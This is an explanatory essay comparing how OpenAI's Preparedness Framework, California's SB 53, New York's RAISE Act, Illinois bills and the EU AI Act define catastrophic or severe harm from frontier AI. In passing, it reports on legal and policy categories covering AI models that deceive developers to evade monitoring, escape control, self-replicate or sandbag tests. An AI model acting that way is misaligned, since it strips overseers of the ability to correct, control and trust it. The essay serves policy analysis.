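# How AI developers' safety frameworks and state laws define severe harm

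## What a severity definition is and who writes one

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish policies on the worst things those systems might do, and since 2025 a few American states have passed laws on the same subject. Each of these texts needs some statement of how bad an outcome must be before it counts as severe or catastrophic. That statement is a severity definition, and the published ones differ a great deal. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT sets the mark at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law, SB 53, sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. (The full text is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies.)

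If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold for the number of people harmed is about forty times California's, and its threshold for financial damage is at least two hundred times California's. But these may not be competing definitions of the same thing. OpenAI uses its thresholds to decide which dangers deserve its closest attention, while California uses its own to decide what companies must disclose. OpenAI also says its safety work covers many harms below its thresholds.

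### Frontier models and voluntary frameworks

Both texts concern frontier models, a term that usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment. SB 53 defines a frontier model more precisely, as a foundation model that its developer has trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, produces many kinds of output and adapts to a wide range of tasks.

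The technical case for that number is weak. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces it to a 2023 Biden administration executive order, which set it before any model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have done so by 2030. Maldonado argues that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers can distil much of a large model's ability into a small one, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer a question. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below California's threshold in 2025 even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than similar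 models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, so a smaller model that helped someone kill a thousand people would fall outside it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and might then need further legislation. It also told California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. That annual review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

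A voluntary framework is a safety policy that a company writes and revises by its own choice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

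Most of these policies work in roughly the same way. The company begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from its AI to a catastrophe, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that path possible, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company commits to tighter security and stronger limits on use, and often to holding the model back until those are ready. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting a release in nine. A severity definition comes at the start of this process, when the company decides which paths lead to harm bad enough to need a threshold.

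Since the company owns the policy, it can also loosen it. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model it judged to pose more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed the release of "high risk" models with suitable precautions. OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that another rewrite was under way.

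### What SB 53 added

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk from that model and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models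 they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The state's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that it prescribes no particular standards or test methods, but requires a company to follow whatever it has written down. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The legislature has defined what counts as a catastrophe, but each company still chooses the thresholds that would show a model could cause one.

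New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states, and both newer laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union regulates what it calls systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Some companies, including OpenAI, now maintain a compliance framework alongside their voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written for compliance, uses both the statutory phrase "foreseeable and material" and the company's own term, "severe harm".

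### The six parts of a severity definition

A severity definition has six parts. The number of people harmed gets most of the attention, but changing any of the other five can also change whether an event counts as severe.

1. The number of people. SB 53 requires more than 50; an earlier draft required more than 100, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records. Summaries can slip here: Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the figure as 50 or more, but exactly 50 victims would not meet the statute's test.

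2. The kind of injury. OpenAI counts death and "grave" injury, California death and "serious" injury. SB 53's list of defined terms has no entry for serious injury.

3. The amount and kind of money. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of "economic damage", while SB 53 counts more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, tangible or intangible. Output that a region loses during a long power cut is plainly economic damage. Whether it is also loss of property is open to argument.

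4. The causal link to the model. Under SB 53 the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, through one of three listed kinds of conduct. The phrase in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill also known as SB 3444 and separate from the law that Illinois enacted, is "caused or materially enabled".

5. The unit counted. SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and losses "arising from a single incident". Ten separate attacks that killed ten people each would come to 100 deaths, and none of the ten would qualify. OpenAI's definition does not state whether events add up.

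6. The probability required. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk". In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 forerunner of its current policy, catastrophic risk meant any risk that "could result in" the harm, which on its face admits very small chances.

One definition can be broader than another in some of these parts and narrower in others, so their figures alone don't show which is broader. HB 3506, another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" that a developer's work "will result in" more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Whether this is broader than California's definition depends on the event. The Illinois figure is twice California's, and "will result in" reads as a stricter link than California's "materially contribute", since a model can contribute to a disaster without producing it. But "non-trivial" is arguably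 an easier test to meet than California's "material".

New York's original RAISE Act shows how requiring a causal link can narrow which harms a law covers. While the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor", and the developer could not reasonably have prevented the harm otherwise. The Forum considered California's standard broader because it had none of these qualifiers. New York has since amended its law to bring it closer to California's wording.

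### Choosing dangers, triggering duties and fixing liability

A severity definition can help a company choose which dangers to study. OpenAI gives a danger its closest monitoring only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must also reach the severity threshold, be new (impossible to cause as described with the tools of about 2021), and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met all five criteria in 2025. If OpenAI had set the severity threshold at 50 people, more dangers could have met that criterion, though each would still have had to meet the other four.

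A definition can also trigger a safeguard or a duty. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI defines both levels by their effect on the risk of severe harm. A law may require a report to a public office or, like the original RAISE Act, ban the release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Vague wording weakens such a trigger, as Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues about Europe, where developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents". The Institute suggests that doubt about what the duty covers may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

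In a liability law, a severity definition can determine who pays after a disaster. SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol.

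Whether a lower figure makes a rule stricter therefore depends on the definition's legal effect. If a definition triggers a reporting duty, lowering the number of victims from 100 to 50 makes companies report more. The same change in SB 3444 would extend the developer's protection to smaller disasters and leave more victims without a claim. SB 3444, which sets the figure at 100, is therefore not simply a more lenient version of SB 53, which sets it at 50.

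### Harm and the risk of harm

SB 3444 concerns harm that has already happened, while the voluntary frameworks and the state laws on catastrophic risk mostly concern harm that might happen, so their definitions can apply before anyone has died. SB 53 defines the risk directly. OpenAI defines the harm, but the rest of its policy deals with the risk of that harm. OpenAI writes in the policy that experience with earlier models is an incomplete guide to new kinds of risk, and that a company may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

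In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it step by step. That finding was enough to require stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone had used Astra to cause severe harm.

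SB 53 deals with actual harm separately, in its list of critical safety incidents. One entry is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The others do not require 50 victims. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or the loss of control of a model, if even one person suffers bodily injury as a result. It must also report a case with no injury if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

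## State laws with figures, and European law without them

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, so a close reading of one statute covers all three. The wording comes from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called the law the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. In the full text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. Most of the phrases in that sentence narrow the definition.

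### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

The sentence begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but SB 53 doesn't define either adjective. Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, and a fact material if it is important enough to affect a decision. Neither word sets a minimum probability. A company might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will help cause a disaster. That risk might be material if the disaster would kill a million people and immaterial if it would kill 51, but the law doesn't specify whether materiality depends on the size of the harm.

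The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk without being deployed, for example when only the company's own staff use it or when it is stored on a server from which someone might steal it.

The risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. A material chance of a material contribution is enough, even if the contribution is not certain. The model need not be the main cause. If a group makes a nerve agent with a model's help and releases it, the group's own acts are the main cause of the deaths, but the developer may still have contributed materially. It remains unsettled how much help is enough.

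The threshold for harm to people is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The dead and the seriously injured count together, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed no one would meet it. Describing the threshold as "fifty deaths" is a worse mistake than writing "50 or more", because in many disasters the injured far outnumber the dead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, contains the first mistake. Its opening synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those resulting in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", though the next page gives the correct wording.

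SB 53 does not define "serious injury". Its list of critical safety incidents refers to "bodily injury", and its rule on urgent disclosures refers to "serious physical injury". A court could infer that legislators meant something broader where they left out "bodily" and "physical", perhaps including severe psychological harm. It could as easily attribute the difference to loose drafting.

An incident can qualify instead by causing "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property. Since property may be intangible, stolen funds and destroyed data could count, as could wrecked buildings. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and cut its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count, well below the threshold. The $1 billion figure is not adjusted for inflation, so it will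 slowly become easier to meet, while the number of people who must be harmed stays the same. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2036 would buy what about $744 million buys in 2026.

All of this harm must arise "from a single incident". The committee's September analysis supports this reading, because it lists the deaths and the damage together and then adds that "such harm" must arise from a single incident. But the phrase in the law comes directly after the words about property, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the financial harm and that deaths can add up across events. The law doesn't define "incident", so it is also unclear when several events count as one.

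The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This list probably excludes more harms than any of the figures do. A model's help with building a conventional bomb would not count as help with a listed weapon, however many people the bomb killed. The item on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out more or less alone, so a hacker who used a model and supervised each step could do $10 billion of damage without meeting it. Crimes other than the four on the list don't count unless they are also cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of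 the matching Illinois list includes fraud, but the statutes use the term "theft by false pretense", which is narrower because a fraud can occur without anyone taking property.

The committee's analysis does explain why these kinds of conduct are on the list. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts, to advise on regulation. The group recommended that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. According to the committee, each item on the list would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. This argument fits weapons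 and hacking better than theft or assault, which have never required expertise. For theft and assault, the committee relies on the model's ability to act with little or no human prompting.

The exclusions cover risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They also cover harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

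SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition above applies to the safety frameworks and reports. The second, in the law's whistleblower protections, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout. The law can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to cover that model in its framework.

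### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

The figures come from SB 1047. An early version of that bill defined a "hazardous capability" rather than a harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The harms were a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human.

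By August 2024, when both houses passed the bill, the term had become "critical harm". Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cyberattacks and autonomous conduct qualify if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. For weapons, the only measure is mass casualties. The definitions give no number for "mass casualties". Emergency planners often use the phrase for any event with more victims than local services can treat, which might be a dozen people in a small town, so the bill's threshold could have been well below or well above 50.

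SB 1047's definition was also looser than SB 53's in ways that have nothing to do with numbers:

- It covered a "series of cyberattacks" as well as a single one.
- It covered a model that only gave a human attacker precise instructions.
- It raised the $500 million each year in line with California's consumer prices.
- It ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

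With the catch-all, a company could not be sure that a danger was outside the definition just because it was not on the list. SB 53 has no similar provision.

Newsom did not criticize the bill's definition of severe harm in his veto message. In the passages that the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

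SB 53 was the attempt to follow the working group's advice, and its definition changed considerably during 2025. The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (July 2025) describes a draft whose definition required the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model had a "dangerous capability" if it could, among other things, "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack or, with limited human intervention, commit a serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson and kidnapping.

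By September, the threshold number of people had halved, but nearly every other part of the definition had become stricter. It covered only single incidents and no longer included schemes or courses of conduct. Assisting a cyberattack no longer counted. "Limited human intervention" had become no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The felonies now included only murder and assault, in addition to extortion and theft, which were already listed. The definition also had new exclusions for public information and federal activity, and a new rule on equity.

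California's enacted definition is broader than the July draft in some cases and narrower in others, so lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 did not make it twice as broad. A single nerve-agent attack with 70 victims meets the enacted definition but would not have met the draft's. A campaign of 20 smaller attacks with 150 victims in all could have met the draft's definition as one scheme, but under the enacted law each attack would have to qualify separately. For cyberattacks, the enacted definition is clearly narrower, because it kept the billion-dollar figure and dropped attacks that humans direct.

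### No recorded reason for the figures

According to the September analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty and narrowing "various definitions". The analysis doesn't list the reduction from 100 people to 50 among these amendments, perhaps because it was one of the few changes that made the bill stricter. It also doesn't explain why legislators made that change, why they chose 50 rather than 20 or 500, or why 50 people is paired with a billion dollars of property damage.

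The working group doesn't give a reason either. The recommendations on thresholds that the committee quotes are about which models and developers a law should cover. The group pointed out that small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, so a threshold based on company size may miss them. It also advised lawmakers to provide a way to update "specific quantitative values" or replace the metrics altogether. California's yearly review follows that advice only in part, since it doesn't cover the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

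Opponents did not object to the figures in the severity definition. In a letter that the committee reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about the revenue threshold, the penalties, the reporting schedule and the treatment of companies that modify other firms' models. They came closest to discussing the severity definition when they called the whistleblower test, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, inherently subjective. Anthropic, which supported the bill, summarised the definition in its letter without figures, as a "mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

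The figures therefore look like a drafting choice that neither side thought worth contesting. That is understandable in a disclosure law, where falling within the definition mostly means paperwork. But anyone who must later decide a borderline case, such as whether two explosions a day apart are one incident, will find little in these records about which cases the drafters meant the number to separate.

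### New York's hundred people

The first New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act set the threshold for critical harm at the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage, and the bill passed with the same figures. Under the passed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime.

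New York's list of crimes was far longer than California's, covering any offence in the state's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York also had no single-incident rule, so victims of separate events could arguably have been counted together towards the 100.

The strict causal tests that the Future of Privacy Forum criticised applied only to "a harm inflicted by an intervening human actor". To count, such a harm also had to be one that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. Neither the tests nor this condition applied if a model acted on its own and no human came between it and the victims. The tests would have mattered most for weapons, where a human attacker is almost always involved.

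In March 2026 New York replaced the whole article. The new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition nearly word for word, including its three kinds of conduct, its exclusions and its rule on equity. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm".

The change makes New York's definition easier to meet for a single attack with a biological weapon, because the state halved its threshold and "materially contribute" is probably easier to show than "caused or materially enabled". But the state also dropped the long list of crimes and added the single-incident rule. A model that committed arson on its own initiative and killed 120 people would have met the old definition. It would meet the new one only if the fires counted as murder or assault, or if the model had escaped someone's control.

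### Illinois and its other bills

Illinois enacted the same definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act differs from California's law mainly in what it requires of companies, above all a yearly independent audit from 2028. Unlike California's law, it has no second version of the definition for whistleblowers, so a whistleblower's report about a catastrophic risk has to concern a frontier model.

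Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. This is hard to dispute for the severity definition. But the states' agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, because New York and Illinois adopted California's wording, and California left no explanation of it.

Illinois bills have used other figures. SB 3444, the liability bill that Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4, 2026, closely follows New York's original definition, with the same figures and causal phrase. The Illinois General Assembly text also covers crimes that require only ordinary negligence, whereas New York's original definition required at least gross negligence. The broader definition helps developers because the bill shields them from liability. The bill has stalled. Its legislative record,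 the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows four deadlines between March and May, then a return to the Assignments committee on May 22. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass.

A rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable for certain harms to children and set up a system for reporting incidents. Fortune gives the bill's figure as "50 or more people". But the bill's text repeats California's finding about the future risks of smaller companies' models almost word for word, so its definition may well use California's "more than 50" instead.

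| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial harm | Causal link | Events that count together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Caused or materially enabled | Includes a series of cyberattacks | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Materially contribute | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Superseded |
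| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Materially contribute | Single incident | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled | No limit stated | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Materially contribute | Single incident | In force from January 2027 |
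| SB 315, Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Materially contribute | Single incident | In force from January 2027 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled | No limit stated | Returned to committee in May 2026 |

### Systemic risk in the European Union

SB 3444 would also have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy the bill by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI. Although the bill uses thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, it would have accepted as equivalent a system that has no such figures.

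The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses numbers to help decide which companies have extra duties, but not to define how bad an outcome must be. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in the class that poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. As the California working group noted, European regulators can also consider factors such as the size of the training data, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

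Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many companies and products that build on a model.

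The European definition uses the word "significant" where California's uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It also covers a much wider range of harms, because damage to fundamental rights or to society can qualify even if nobody is killed or loses property. The two laws differ most in how they treat harm that is spread out. Suppose a model running by itself cheated ten million people out of $200 each. The total would be $2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, California's definition excludes all of them. Under the European definition, the spread is part of what makes a risk systemic.

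The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three roughly match California's list, although the Code's cyber offence category also covers models that help a human attacker. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, has no counterpart in SB 53.

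The Code doesn't set a number of victims for any of the four risks. Signatories must instead define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and decide which tiers are unacceptable. California law already defines the disaster that a company's thresholds concern, whereas a European signatory must also judge severity, and the regulator decides whether that judgement is adequate.

A figure in a law settles the order of magnitude of a catastrophic harm, but the exact number will seldom decide whether a risk is catastrophic, because no company can forecast before a release whether misuse of its model would injure 45 people or 55. A developer in California can't reasonably argue that only a pandemic is severe enough to consider. In Europe, the answer to that argument would have to rest on the word "significant".

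### Serious incidents

For events that have already happened, the AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and here its threshold is far lower than California's 51 people. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
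- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to count as a serious incident. The Act sets no minimum sum for property damage, lists no weapons or crimes, and does not require the AI system's contribution to be material. The Code of Practice applies these outcomes to general-purpose models and sorts them by kind, not by number of victims. It sets an earlier reporting deadline for a disruption of critical infrastructure than for a death.

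Under SB 53, a single injury is enough to require a report only if it results from a loss of control or a breach of a model's weights. For other harm, the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the three kinds of conduct apply again. A developer whose chatbot indirectly led to one user's death could therefore have to report a serious incident under European law but not under SB 53. The European threshold is lower but also less definite, since "indirectly" could cover a long chain of causes and "serious harm" to property has no minimum figure.

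## OpenAI: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars

European law can require a report after one death, and the American state laws start at 51 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework starts in the thousands. OpenAI has twice defined the outcomes it most wants to prevent, in footnotes to the beta version of December 2023 and the second version of April 2025.

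In the 2023 footnote, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that might cause "the severe harm or death of many individuals" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition included existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the term "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and changed "many individuals" to thousands of people.

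| Part of the definition | December 2023: catastrophic risk | April 2025: severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | "Many individuals" | Thousands |
| Kind of injury | Death or "severe harm" | Death or "grave injury" |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Unchanged |
| Causal link to the model | None | None in the definition, though the criteria for tracking a danger include one |
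| Events that count together | No rule | No rule |
| Probability | Any risk that "could result in" the harm | None |

### What changed between the two footnotes

It's unclear whether OpenAI raised its threshold for deaths in 2025, because the earlier wording, "many", could mean 50 or 50,000, though the financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars suggests that the company had large disasters in mind. But the new wording, "thousands", makes it much harder to argue that an attack with 300 victims qualifies. Dropping existential risk from the footnote made no practical difference, since anything that threatened humanity would also kill thousands.

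OpenAI defines neither "grave injury" nor "severe harm", but "grave injury" is probably narrower. A person can suffer severe harm by losing their savings or their sanity, whereas "injury" more naturally suggests damage to the body.

OpenAI kept the same financial figure and has not explained why it chose that amount. Taking the minimums as 2,000 people and $200 billion, the 2025 definition equates one death or grave injury with $100 million of damage. California's figures equate one death or serious injury with about $20 million. Nobody seems to have intended either ratio as an exchange rate, but the comparison suggests that it is harder for a purely financial disaster to qualify under OpenAI's definition than for a deadly one. This matters most for cyberattacks. OpenAI's broader term, "economic damage", offsets the difference to some extent.

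Neither footnote sets a minimum for how much the model must have contributed to the harm. That would be a serious omission in a liability law, because someone must decide after a disaster whether the developer was responsible. It matters less in a policy for preventing disasters, and in 2025 OpenAI addressed causation in its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

OpenAI seems willing to add separate events together, at least in some cases, though this is clearer from other passages in the 2025 framework than from the footnote. The risks it associates with biological and chemical capabilities include a higher "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. In cybersecurity, it worries about the volume of existing kinds of attack. It also describes models that might survive and copy themselves without human help, committing illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe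 harm". A hundred attacks that killed 30 people each would cause 3,000 deaths, which is plausibly severe harm by OpenAI's definition, though California would count none of them.

The 2025 footnote gives no probability because it defines a harm, whereas the 2023 footnote defined a risk. The rest of the newer framework refers to "plausible" threat models, "meaningful" increases in risk and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, all without numbers. A company could adopt this language whether it accepted a 1% annual chance of severe harm or a one-in-a-million chance. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, considered the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

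### The five criteria for tracking a danger

OpenAI calls a capability a Tracked Category if its risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It measures these capabilities in every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI says it based these five criteria partly on Meta's framework.

An outcome can count as "net new" even if it has happened before, as long as it was not previously possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". For example, terrorists made biological and chemical weapons long before frontier AI existed, but a model that let novices make them would still create a new risk, because novices could not make them before.

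OpenAI's severity criterion applies to a whole area of capability, so biology meets it if some plausible misuse would kill thousands of people, even if most misuse would not. The safeguards for that category can then also prevent much smaller attacks.

OpenAI can leave a danger untracked even if it is severe enough to qualify. In 2023 it tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, a list of capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria for tracking. OpenAI explained that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Neither reason concerns the size of a nuclear disaster.

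OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements for each Research Category, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The other four Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on tests).

By contrast, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate Tracked Category, although faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly. OpenAI worries that new capabilities might appear faster than its staff could identify and control the risks, with consequences that it calls hard to predict. A risk can evidently meet the severity criterion without an estimate of casualties if the chain of events is worrying enough.

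### Why persuasion dropped out

Persuasion was one of four categories OpenAI tracked in 2023. A model would reach the High level if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. At the Critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI described this as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

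In 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. It explained that the framework concerns risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't specify which criteria they failed, but severity is the most likely, since the explanation refers to that definition. If a model helped someone steal an election, there might be no deaths, no injuries and little economic damage, so the event would fall outside OpenAI's definition however large the election was. Lowering the threshold from thousands of people to 50 wouldn't change this. OpenAI would have to count a different kind of harm, as European law does when it includes damage to fundamental rights and to society.

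Persuasion might also fail two of the other criteria. The harm may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, because opinions usually change gradually and voters can often reverse a bad decision. Persuasion is also difficult to measure. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought the company's terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, partly because developers find it hard to test for before a release. The researcher also considered persuasion more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

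These arguments apply better to ordinary propaganda than to the Critical level of 2023. A model that could control governments could start a war, which is surely a plausible path to thousands of deaths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz agreed about the milder forms, but didn't believe society could cope with a model at the Critical level, even with advance warning. He also pointed out that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

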